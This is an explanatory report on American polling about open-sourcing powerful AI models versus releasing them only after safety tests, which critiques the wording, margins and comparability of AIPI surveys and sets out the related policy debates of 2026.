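# American public opinion on open-sourcing powerful AI models or releasing them only once proven safe

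## What open release means and how polls ask about it

Open release is the publication of an AI model in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. Pollsters usually call it "open source". A developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and give customers remote access, and can withhold that access until tests satisfy the company or a government that the model is safe. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US group that favours caution on AI and sponsors many polls on the subject, asked Americans about open-sourcing powerful models in 2023 and 2024. Few other pollsters have done so, and far more of their questions concern safety conditions, which are rules that let a company build or release a model only after a stated test, review or proof of safety. The two subjects are easy to confuse, but a person's view on one does not determine their view on the other.

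### Weights, licences and servers

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. A comparatively short program then combines them with the user's text to produce a reply. Nearly all the expense is in training, so anyone with a copy of the weights has most of what the developer paid for.

The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model from a Chinese company, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per number that comes to 5.6 terabytes. Squeezing each number into half a byte still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. "Anyone can download it" is true, then, but the people who actually run the largest open models mostly own or rent serious hardware. (Smaller ones run on a laptop.)

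The same model shows how open weights differ from access through a company's servers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model on October 23, 2026, customers could pay to send it requests over the internet, but the weights were still private, and Moonshot promised to publish them by November 4. Until then, Moonshot could watch for abuse, block a customer, change the model overnight or switch it off. Once the weights were out, it could do none of this with other people's copies.

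A model released with open weights is also not necessarily fully open source. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets others read, change and share it. A developer that publishes only weights may keep the training data and training code private, so outsiders can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it or see what went into it. Even specialists use the terms differently. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) sorts models by licence alone and reserves "fully open" for those under a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, comes with Moonshot's own licence. Poll respondents who hear "open source" probably have none of these distinctions in mind.

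Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone who downloads the files can easily make perfect copies. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a better version, ask people to delete the old one, and sue those who break the licence, but it cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers.

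### The arguments for and against

Supporters of open release argue first that it widens access. A hospital or small firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines, without sending private records to a supplier or fearing that the supplier will raise its prices or withdraw the product. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance listed lower costs among the benefits when it urged lawmakers to preserve open-weight models. Supporters also say that independent researchers can examine a published model for flaws that its maker missed or chose not to disclose, and that if many organisations hold capable models, no handful of companies decides who may use them and for what. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in support of openness. *Supporting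 Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) summarises the letter as arguing for access, competition, user control and security, with targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Many of the signatories also stand to gain, including Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed.

Opponents of open release fear misuse above all. The makers of the Firefox browser publish fixes to its code before the fixed version reaches users, and the *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI describes an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Closed models can do similar things, but their developers can refuse the request and close the account. The safeguards in an open-weight model are part of the file users download, and a user with modest skill can train the model a little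 further until it stops refusing. Some developers therefore try to weaken the ability itself. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured how well that model could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced the skill before publishing it. This is harder to undo than a refusal, but further training may restore some of the skill, and nobody can recall the model if that happens.

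Much of the dispute is about what a new open model adds. If criminals can already do the same damage with an older open model, another release changes little for them and gives defenders a free tool. That reasoning does not apply to the first model that can give real help with a biological weapon. Someone who accepts both arguments could favour open release for most models and oppose it for a few, but could not express that view in answer to a yes-or-no question about "powerful AI models".

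### Four policies that polls run together

A ban on open release would let companies build powerful models and sell access to them, but not publish the weights. Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and that Nvidia organised an open letter in reply. Anthropic, a leading developer of closed models, said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the conditions it wanted would have much the same effect.

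A required test means that someone must examine a model for dangerous abilities before its public release, but it does not by itself give any official the power to block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing one such plan, observed that the requirement would bind only as far as the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It thought that legal liability for severe harms would have to provide the consequences for breaking the plan's other obligations.

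Official approval goes further, since a model stays off the market until an agency agrees to its release. A halt to building applies even earlier, requiring companies to stop developing models above some level of power until someone has proved that they are safe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That ban would also restrict building, whether or not the developer meant to publish anything.

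Take a hypothetical model, Heron, whose developer would like to publish the weights.

| Policy | What it means for Heron | Can the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open release | The developer may sell access but must keep the weights private | No, even after a flawless test |
| Required test | The developer or an outside assessor tests Heron first | Yes, once the test is complete |
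| Official approval | An agency weighs the evidence and decides | Only if the agency agrees |
| Halt until safety is proved | Nobody may train Heron yet | There are no weights to publish |

A person can support both required safety tests and open release. Suppose that Ruth, a voter, distrusts large technology companies and wants capable models in many hands, but thinks it reckless to publish a powerful model without first finding out whether it would help somebody make a virus. She would say yes if a pollster asked whether the government should require safety tests before release, and yes again if asked whether companies should be free to open-source powerful models. Her answers are consistent because she wants models tested and then published. Her neighbour might oppose both. He has no faith in government testing, but he wants the model's weights kept private because nobody could take them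 back after release. If a poll found that 75% of people support required tests, that figure would include Ruth but not her neighbour, and the poll would not show how many of those supporters oppose open release.

Real cases also combine the two. Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for a dangerous skill and then published it, although the testing was voluntary and Moonshot judged the results itself. Testing is harder before an open release, because the tester has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and must examine the model without them. If Heron will stay on the company's servers, the tester can count the company's filters and monitoring as part of the protection.

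"Proven safe" is a much stricter standard than "tested", which doesn't even imply that a model passed. Suppose Heron's testers ran 3,000 independent trials, typical of ordinary use, without one dangerous result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds about one in a thousand. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that Heron fails less than once in a thousand uses, but at a million uses a day, that still allows nearly a thousand failures daily. The trials also don't represent attackers, who search for the one request that works. A proof of safety would have to cover requests that no tester thought of and, for open weights, every altered version that anyone might make. No developer can offer that today, so "only once proven safe" literally amounts to "not for now", though a respondent who chooses it may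 only mean "after careful testing".

Politicians' language is no more exact. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Both supporters of required tests and people who want official approval could agree with that statement.

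### Open models and American law in late 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months. A choice about release is therefore partly a choice about timing, because an ability that a closed developer controls today may be downloadable by spring from a company that most American rules don't cover.

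American law has no general ban on open release, and no statute requires federal approval. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 30 days before launch. The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported that the detailed framework, which followed in August, would leave out open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Hess reported that the exemption covered open-weight models from US companies (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). The federal review therefore applied to closed models and not to these open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once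 released.

How voluntary the review remains is disputed. By October, Conner (2026) was describing it as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, under a framework the White House had still not published.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial AI bills before Congress, none of which has become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow, which makes it closer to a rule on building models than on releasing them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative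 Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### How to read the polls

A topline is a poll question's exact wording and its published result for the whole sample. The wording matters as much as the number because the same people can produce different majorities when asked "Should companies be allowed to open-source powerful AI?" and "Should the government ban it?"

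The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure by chance, because the poll surveyed only a sample. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) from a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a result near 50%, that is about 3 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Results for smaller groups, such as Republicans under 30, are much less precise. The formula doesn't account for errors from loaded wording or an unrepresentative sample.

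That last danger depends on how the pollster finds respondents. A probability panel starts from a random draw, often of home addresses, so that nearly everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online, usually for small rewards. The polling firm then weights their answers, counting members of underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the firm does not measure. For example, people who volunteer for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, which could skew a poll about AI. Firms also publish margins of error for opt-in samples, but those figures are valid only if weighting has made the sample behave like a random one.

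Most of the questions are forced-choice, meaning that respondents pick from stated options, which may or may not include "not sure." Some are two-sided, giving an argument for and an argument against before asking for an answer. The "not sure" option is especially important on a subject as unfamiliar as model weights. Without it, people who have no opinion must either skip the question or invent an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

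To compare a question that offered "not sure" with one that did not, it helps to work out the share of the decided. If F is the percentage in favour and O the percentage opposed,

share of the decided = 100 × F / (F + O).

With 42% in favour, 28% opposed and 30% unsure, the share of the decided in favour is 42/70, or 60%. This calculation assumes that the unsure would divide in the same way as everyone else, which nobody has checked. It also uses fewer responses, in this example 700 out of 1,000, which widens the margin of error to about 3.6 points. And it can make a policy that hardly anyone has thought about look more popular than it is. If 30% are in favour, 10% opposed and 60% unsure, the share of the decided in favour is 75%.

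## Two polls that asked directly about open-sourcing powerful models

In September 2023, AIPI asked Americans whether powerful AI models should be open source, and opponents outnumbered supporters two to one. When it asked again in May 2024, the ratio was nearly four to one. These results are almost the only direct evidence of what the public thinks about open release. Both polls used online panels, and AIPI campaigns for caution on AI, so the question wording needs closer scrutiny than the percentages.

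### September 2023: 47% against, 23% in favour

YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters online for AIPI between September 2 and 6, 2023. A week later, AIPI reported in the press release *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. The remaining 30% took neither side. The margin of error was 3.2 points.

The press release does not include the question. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that Zach Stein-Perlman wrote and kept updating after publication, quotes part of it. The option that 23% chose was "we should open source powerful AI models", and Stein-Perlman noted that respondents answered "after reading brief arguments". AIPI's question was therefore probably two-sided, and it used almost the same answer option as the 2024 poll. Neither document reproduces the arguments, so readers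 cannot judge whether the question was balanced. A sentence about terrorists or monopolies could have moved the result by several points.

In a note at the foot of the release, AIPI acknowledged that open-sourcing a model typically means publishing its weights. It expected most respondents not to know what weights were, so it left them out of the poll's wording and accepted "a slight cost of technical precision".

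Using "open source" instead of "weights" was sensible, because voters would have had to guess what "weights" meant. But "open source" may also have meant different things to different voters, such as a free program or a chatbot that costs nothing to use, and to some perhaps nothing at all. The 47% shows that many voters disliked the idea as AIPI described it, but not how many understood that the choice was between a model anyone could download to their own computer and one offered as a service on the developer's computers.

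In a second release from the same survey, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, AIPI described a need for an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and said it would fill that role. A group with that aim can still collect honest answers, and YouGov, a commercial polling firm, did the interviewing. The sponsor's influence comes from choosing what to ask and what to put in the headline.

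### May 2024: 56% against, 15% in favour

AIPI surveyed 1,053 people through web panels on May 3, 2024. AIPI's published toplines include the full question, which began, "Lately there is a debate around open source AI models", and defined these as "models where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them".

Respondents then read that supporters argue public access "democratizes AI" and ensures that its power and benefits reach "the masses" rather than being "concentrated in the hands of a few entities". They also read that opponents say the models "are becoming dangerous", that bad actors could use them "to build biological weapons, spread propaganda and more", and that powerful ones "must be controlled". They then answered the question "What do you think? Should we open source powerful AI models?"

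| | Yes | No | Don't know | "No" among the decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 56% | 29% | 79% |
| Democrats | 25% | 48% | 27% | 66% |
| Independents | 15% | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Republicans | 5% | 74% | 21% | 94% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group. Democrats and independents were both 48% opposed, but more independents had no view, so among people who took a side, independents were more likely to be opposed.

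The Republican figure is the most striking, but it comes from a small group of roughly 325 people. That number is an estimate, because AIPI's toplines do not give the number of respondents in each party. If 74% of Republicans, 48% of everyone else and 56% of the total said no, then Republicans made up (56 − 48)/(74 − 48), or about 31%, of the weighted sample.

The answers from the poll's 325 Republicans carry less information than 325 random answers would. A simple random sample of 1,053 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, but AIPI reported 4.9. The most likely reason is heavy weighting, which makes the result depend more on some respondents and so reduces the effective sample size. A random sample of 0.25 × (1.96/0.049)², or 400 people, would have the same margin. About 125 of those 400 would be Republicans, so the margin on their 74% is about 8 points. The 26-point gap between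 the parties has a margin of about 12 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but its true size might be 15 points or 35.

Apart from chance, another concern is that the Republicans in this sample were wary of AI in general, with 73% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 53% of Democrats. When AIPI (2025) asked the same question the following January, the figures were 53% and 48%. By June 2026, in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the order had reversed, with 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats concerned, although that poll covered only likely voters. Either Republicans in general were unusually anxious about AI in the spring of 2024, or the ones in this panel were. An AIPI poll that TIME reported in the summer of 2024 offers some support for the first explanation. In it, Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to want a ban on exporting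 powerful models to adversaries, close to the 16-point gap in May. Either way, the 74% figure may not reflect Republicans' views on open release in 2026.

### Why 67% and 79% do not make a trend

Among people who took a side, opposition was 47/(47 + 23), or 67%, in 2023 and 56/(56 + 15), or 79%, in 2024. The share who took no side hardly changed. The 12-point increase is larger than its margin of error, which is about 6 points based on the published margins. However, it suggests that Americans turned against open release over the winter only if AIPI measured the same thing in the same way both times.

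The 2023 and 2024 polls are probably not directly comparable. YouGov interviewed voters in 2023, while the 2024 toplines refer only to "respondents" from unnamed web panels. AIPI weighted the 2024 sample by education, gender, race, past vote and "survey engagement", a term it did not define. It did not list age, so the weighting would not have directly corrected for too many retired people answering on the one Friday the poll ran. The arguments presented in the two polls may also have differed. Any of these differences could shift a result by several points without anyone changing their mind.

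Other AIPI questions from the same months provide a rough check on whether the public had grown more afraid of AI in general. According to AI Impacts, 62% of voters in a July 2023 AIPI poll agreed that "it would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed". In May 2024, 50% agreed with the same statement, though growing fear should have raised that figure. The share who said keeping AI from bad actors matters more than sharing its benefits went from 65% to 66%.

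People could have become less supportive of open release in particular, but a change of panel explains the numbers at least as well. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company would keep open-sourcing powerful AI, and the reaction was sharply divided, according to Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024). But few voters follow such announcements. To measure a change in opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question of the same kind of sample, preferably at the same point in the interview. Monmouth University came close in 2023, when it repeated several AI questions from its 2015 survey, but nobody has done this for open release.

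### The 2024 question, clause by clause

The first half of AIPI's definition, "the code is public," is wrong or only partly right for most of the models that people call open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for example, that Meta's Llama models come with the code needed to run them but not the code that trained them. Few respondents would have answered differently had AIPI got this right, because the second half of the definition, that anyone can use and alter the models, is correct and more important.

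A person who alters an open model changes only a private copy, but the second half of AIPI's definition, "Anyone can use and alter them," could also mislead respondents by suggesting something like a Wikipedia page, where a stranger's edit changes what everybody else sees. A respondent who imagined vandals tampering with the AI that her bank uses would have had a strong but mistaken reason to say no. The definition also left out that a developer cannot recall a published model. Mentioning this might have led more people to say no. Nobody has tested how respondents understood the sentence.

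The two arguments are about equally long, 39 words for supporters and 35 for opponents, and each side gets one main idea. But the opponents' argument is much more vivid because biological weapons are frightening and easy to picture. The supporters' argument relies on the abstract word "democratizes" and the vague phrase "a few entities," and it mentions no person who gains from an open model and no company that loses.

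Suppose AIPI had told respondents that without open models, a handful of companies such as Google and OpenAI will decide which AI a local hospital may use and how much it pays, while opponents worry that wide access could increase misuse. The claims would be nearly the same as in the actual poll, but the more vivid one would favor open models. The 41-point gap would probably have been smaller, though it is unclear by how much.

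The phrase "the masses" may also have reduced support, particularly among Republicans. Spreading power and benefits among the masses, and away from a few, sounds like a left-wing slogan about wealth. That might explain some of the party gap, though this is conjecture. Supporters use different language in their own writing. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), they appealed to American leadership and to "giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on", and they noted that the US military and federal agencies use open-source software. A Republican who disliked the phrase "the masses" could still agree with these arguments.

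AIPI also left much of the case for openness out of its question. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three advantages: outsiders can check the models, progress is faster, and control over AI is less centralised. AIPI mentioned only the last.

AIPI's poll did not present the opponents' best case either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is cautious about open weights, lists problems specific to open release, including the loss of safeguards and monitoring and the risk that later improvements will make a model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. AIPI's respondents read only that bad actors could misuse powerful models, which is also true of closed models. The poll did not explain why publishing the weights makes misuse harder to prevent.

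In AIPI's toplines, the item just above the open-sourcing question is about a ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries. It includes the argument that "terrorists could use powerful US AI models to aid cyber and biological attacks". If respondents saw the items in that order, they had read about biological attacks twice by the time they answered the open-sourcing question. But the published order may not be the order they saw, since pollsters often shuffle questions and the toplines don't show whether these were shuffled.

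The question and its answer options use the word "powerful" six times without defining it. The word narrows the subject to the models most likely to worry people, so the result does not apply to open-source AI in general. Someone who is happy for a university to publish a small translation model could still oppose open-sourcing "powerful" ones. "Powerful models must be controlled" also comes close to presupposing the answer to AIPI's question.

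Respondents decided for themselves what counted as powerful, and the standard has risen since. Princeton Engineering noted that GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Gemini were among the leading models at the time. Anyone can now download far stronger ones. A person who said no in May 2024 may have been thinking of GPT-4, a future machine that could run a laboratory, or an AI from a film.

The "we" in "Should we open source powerful AI models?" is unclear, because neither the respondent nor the government owned a leading model to publish. The question could be about whether the law should let companies publish their models, whether companies ought to publish them, or whether the government should make them do so. A libertarian who thinks Meta is foolish to give its models away but has every right to would answer yes to the first, no to the second, and very firmly no to the third.

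In the export item, by contrast, AIPI asked, "Should we make it illegal", where "we" could only mean the government. So the 56% who opposed open-sourcing powerful models can't all be counted as supporting a ban. A 2025 survey of AI experts avoided this problem by specifying both the policy and the kind of model. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the question was whether to ban future open-source models that could be used to make weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split, even though the question covered only extremely dangerous models. However, experts are not the public, and it is easier to oppose a ban than to support release.

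Respondents could choose only yes, no or don't know. Ruth, the voter in the earlier example who wants powerful models tested and then published, could not have given that answer. She might have picked yes because she favours release eventually, no because she opposes it now, or don't know because neither fits.

Many people who have thought about the subject are in Ruth's position. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with the decision about each model depending on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". It would allow the release of more capable models under the right conditions and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that open weights bring clear benefits, including to safety research. It calls for thorough testing and independent review of any model that might help to make weapons of mass destruction, and opposes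 release only if the model has that ability. A voter who agreed with either document would have struggled to choose among AIPI's three options. The results don't show how many of the 56% wanted to keep powerful models closed for good and how many would have accepted release after a test.

### The case for the wording

AIPI's question has strengths. Many respondents would have been hearing the term "open source AI" for the first time, so AIPI could not have asked about it without an explanation. It defined the term in plain words, stated both sides and let people say that they did not know. The 29% who did so evidently felt no great pressure to pick a side.

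The poll's arguments were also ones that people were making in public. A week after the poll, Princeton Engineering described some observers as excited that AI might be available beyond the big technology companies, and others as alarmed that once a model is out "there's no stopping it from being used for malicious purposes". Biological weapons were part of this debate too. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses expert-level skill in virology as its main example of an ability that would make release irresponsible. A question that omitted this risk would have left out the main reason people oppose open release.

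Some of the imbalance therefore comes from the subject itself. The feared harm is a single terrible event, while the benefits are many and mostly mundane, such as cheaper software or a research project that would otherwise not have happened. Making both sides equally vivid would require understating the opponents' actual argument or exaggerating the supporters'. The word "powerful" is vague, but it does refer to the models in the policy dispute, since hardly anyone wants to restrict small ones.

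The 2024 margin was also large. If every respondent who answered "don't know" had said yes instead, open release would still have lost, by 56% to 44%. If they had stayed undecided, better wording would have had to move 20.5 points from no to yes to produce a tie, which is more than a third of the 56% who were opposed. The 2023 result is less secure, because open release would have won by 53% to 47% if all the undecided had sided with it.

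On balance, the question is good enough to show that in May 2024, after a short and somewhat one-sided account of the debate, many more Americans opposed publishing powerful models than supported it. It is too vague to show which law they wanted, and it is unknown how much the words "biological weapons" contributed to the ratio of nearly four to one.

### The missing later polls

The policy debate intensified greatly after 2024. In August 2026, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warned that rules penalising open-weight systems at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. But no known American poll since May 2024, from either side of the debate, has published a direct question on open release, though one may exist in toplines that went unnoticed.

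The closest thing to a third result comes from an AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. TIME reported that, based on the poll, voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but the article included no question or percentage on the subject, so the remark cannot be counted. TIME also described open-sourcing as releasing a model's "source code", the same mistake AIPI made in its May question, which suggests that the misunderstanding is widespread.

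AIPI appears to have stopped asking directly about open-sourcing. Its January 2025 survey of 1,228 people had twelve items and mentioned open source only once, in detractors' argument that export controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models. In June 2026 AIPI put 35 items to 1,007 likely voters, on subjects including government testing, data centres and a guaranteed off switch, but none on open release. By then downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a direct question would have been far more useful than in 2023.

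Supporters of openness have also commissioned polling, but on other topics. The Little Tech Association, a new group with about 200 member companies, urged the government in July 2026 not to ban access to Chinese open-source models. It also commissioned YouGov to interview 1,275 adults between July 6 and 13. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports results on corporate power, antitrust law, privacy and trust, but none on whether anyone should be able to download a powerful model.

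Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open models, paid for a survey to inform a report on open-source AI, but Drummond, of the polling firm Public First, describes it as a survey of businesses. These sponsors may have expected unfavorable answers to a direct question, or they may equally have thought that antitrust and business use were better subjects for them.

One other record of opinion, a set of comments that individuals and organisations submitted on policy towards open models, points the opposite way. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* reviews these comments. Almost all of them acknowledged risks, but only a minority wanted to ban or severely restrict open models, and nearly all the organisations in that minority were non-profits concerned with AI safety. Many of the supportive commenters thought that the most advanced models should stay closed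 at first, a position that respondents could not express in AIPI's question. The post limits its finding to those "who submitted a comment". These commenters already knew what model weights are, whereas AIPI dropped the word "weights" in 2023 because it expected most voters not to know what it meant.

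## Polls that set open release against China and free speech

In July 2024, two months after its second direct question on open-sourcing, AIPI tied the subject to China and free speech, which voters already had opinions about. It asked what Donald Trump should do about AI if he won a second term. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), an edition of Politico's Digital Future Daily newsletter, reported the results but only paraphrased the questions. The exact wording matters because the choices combined several things.

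### Secure models or free speech

In mid-July, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people online whether Trump should prioritize keeping the United States ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from AI. Safety led by 15 points. Robertson reports that 48% of Trump's voters and 48% of Biden's chose safety. If the whole sample matched them, 33% chose staying ahead of China and 19% were unsure, so safety had the support of about 59% of those who chose a side. Safety's lead was clear but modest, since chance could move the gap by five or six points either way in a sample of this size.

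The free-speech question drew on the views of J.D. Vance, then Trump's running mate. Vance had defended open-weight models as the best way to prevent left-wing bias in AI and had dismissed their risks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*. The reasoning is that the owner of a closed model decides how it answers political questions, and customers must accept its answers. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it to remove a slant they dislike, as easily as they can remove its safeguards.

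AIPI asked respondents to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. They preferred the more secure models by 43 points. The newsletter gives only the gap, so the share choosing security could be anywhere from 43%, if no one chose free speech, to 71.5%, if everyone chose one or the other. If 29% were unsure, as on another question in the same poll, the split was 57% to 14%.

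Robertson went too far in taking this as a sign that few people share the cultural right's free-speech case for open-source AI. The earlier question set safety against China, but in this one both were reasons to choose the secure models. On the estimate above, about 81% of the sample had put one or the other first, so they had a reason to choose security before considering free speech. The other option was labeled "less secure", and its benefit was presented only as a possibility. Respondents who worried about political bias and thought open models were secure enough had no option that matched their view. A cleaner test would ask half the sample whether companies should publish powerful models, ask the other half the same question with the point about bias added, and compare the answers.

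The poll also covered Vance's argument more directly, and only 31% of Trump voters agreed with him that open source was a solution to political bias. Robertson calls this lackluster but doesn't say how many disagreed. On a question about easing rules on power generation for AI, 33% of Trump voters agreed, 37% were opposed and 30% were unsure. If a similar share were unsure on the bias question, about 39% would have disagreed with Vance, but if half were unsure, only about 19% would have.

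The 31% measures belief in one benefit, and someone can believe that open models would reduce bias and still think them too dangerous to publish. Comparing it with the 5% of Republicans who had said yes to open-sourcing powerful models in May therefore doesn't show that a conservative argument increased support sixfold. The newsletter also doesn't show whether AIPI named Vance in the question. If it did, some Trump voters may have been backing the candidate.

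The poll also shows that supporting openness is different from supporting deregulation. When AIPI offered three policies for a second Trump term, 31% of Trump voters wanted the strictest possible rules, 44% wanted to remove barriers while adding rules to make AI safe, and only 3% wanted to remove all regulation. So at least 28% of Trump voters accepted Vance's point about bias without wanting to abolish the rules, which a choice between only security and free speech would not show.

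### Why an export ban is a different question

AIPI asked about a bill to make it "illegal for powerful AI models to be exported" to China and other potential adversaries. In May 2024, 64% were in favour, 13% were against and 23% didn't know. The June figures that TIME reported were 63% in favour and 14% against, and in January 2025 AIPI recorded 63% and 15%. Among those with an opinion, between 81% and 83% were in favour each time.

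The question gave arguments on both sides, including the objection that export controls would be "difficult to enforce without threatening open source AI models". A large majority was still willing to ban exports after hearing this, but that result does not show that the same majority opposes open release.

Publishing a model makes it available abroad. If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, posted its weights on a public website, an engineer in Shanghai could download them with no sale or shipment for customs to stop. The website could block visitors from China, but anyone elsewhere could pass on a copy. To be fully effective, a ban on exporting powerful American models would also have to forbid publishing them.

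AIPI's respondents saw none of this. They read half a sentence about a threat to open source, along with complaints that controls would hurt innovation, favour big companies over small ones and raise costs. The May survey defined open source only in the item printed after this one, and the January survey did not define it at all. Many people who said yes were probably thinking of ordinary exports, in which an American company sells something to a foreign customer. They could also have wanted a ban with an exception for published models, much as the federal review framework of August 2026 exempts American companies' open-weight models.

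In the May poll, the same people answered both questions, and 64% supported the export ban while 56% opposed open-sourcing. AIPI did not publish how many held both views. The overlap could be anywhere from 20% of the sample, the amount by which 64 + 56 exceeds 100, to 56%. At least 8% backed the ban without opposing open-sourcing.

There is also little sign that mentioning open source affected the answers. In June 2026, AIPI asked about controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversary nations. It dropped open source from the critics' argument, which was now that controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. Support was 64%, with 16% opposed. Axios (2024) reported a poll from that December in which 62% supported banning exports of "AI products" to hostile countries. In the May 2024 survey, 61% wanted to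 keep Chinese companies from renting computing power from American firms such as Google and Amazon, and 10% were opposed.

These proposals differ widely in what they would do and whom they would hurt, but support for all of them falls between 61% and 64%. The most likely explanation is that most respondents were answering a simpler question, whether America should help its adversaries with AI. Opposition to helping adversaries could turn people against open release if someone explained the connection, but no published poll has tested this.

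### Bad actors, enemies and strategic advantage

Three AIPI surveys asked which of two goals matters more in AI policy. The wording changed each time.

| Survey | Goal of keeping AI from others | Goal of spreading benefits | Result | Share of the decided for keeping AI from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors" | "Providing the benefits of AI to everyone" | 66% to 19% | 78% |
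| January 2025 | "Keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies" | Giving developers "freedom to innovate" and bring benefits to the public | 52% to 27% | 66% |
| June 2026 | Keeping powerful AI technology from America's enemies, plus "maintaining America's strategic advantage" | Same as January 2025 | 71% to 17% | 81% |

The share of decided respondents fell by 12 points and then rose by 15. Based on the published margins of error, chance accounts for only about 6 points of the fall and 5 of the rise.

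The new wording could explain the whole drop. The earlier question referred to keeping "dangerous" models from "bad actors", a goal hardly anyone would oppose. The later one replaced "dangerous" with "powerful", which leaves more room for doubt. It also replaced "bad actors" with "America's enemies", a narrower group that suggests foreign governments and leaves out domestic fraudsters. The competing goal gained the phrase "freedom to innovate", which appeals to people who care more about business than sharing. All these changes favored the competing goal, so the drop is not evidence that Americans became less worried about misuse over those eight months.

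The rise is harder to explain because the poll changed between January 2025 and June 2026. The rival goal stayed the same, but the security goal now also included keeping America ahead, which could appeal to people who didn't much mind who had the technology. "Models" became "technology", which could include chips. AIPI also switched from a general sample to likely voters and weighted for attention checks.

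News about Chinese AI in the year and a half between the surveys could well have also made people keener to guard American technology. The January survey closed on the 21st, just before the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the American app stores. Support for the security goal rose from 50% to 77% among Democrats and from 56% to 74% among Republicans. If the patriotic phrase alone had caused the increase, support might have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats, though the 9-point difference between the two rises is within the margin of error for groups this small. To separate the effect of wording from that of time, AIPI would have had to ask at least half the June sample the January question again.

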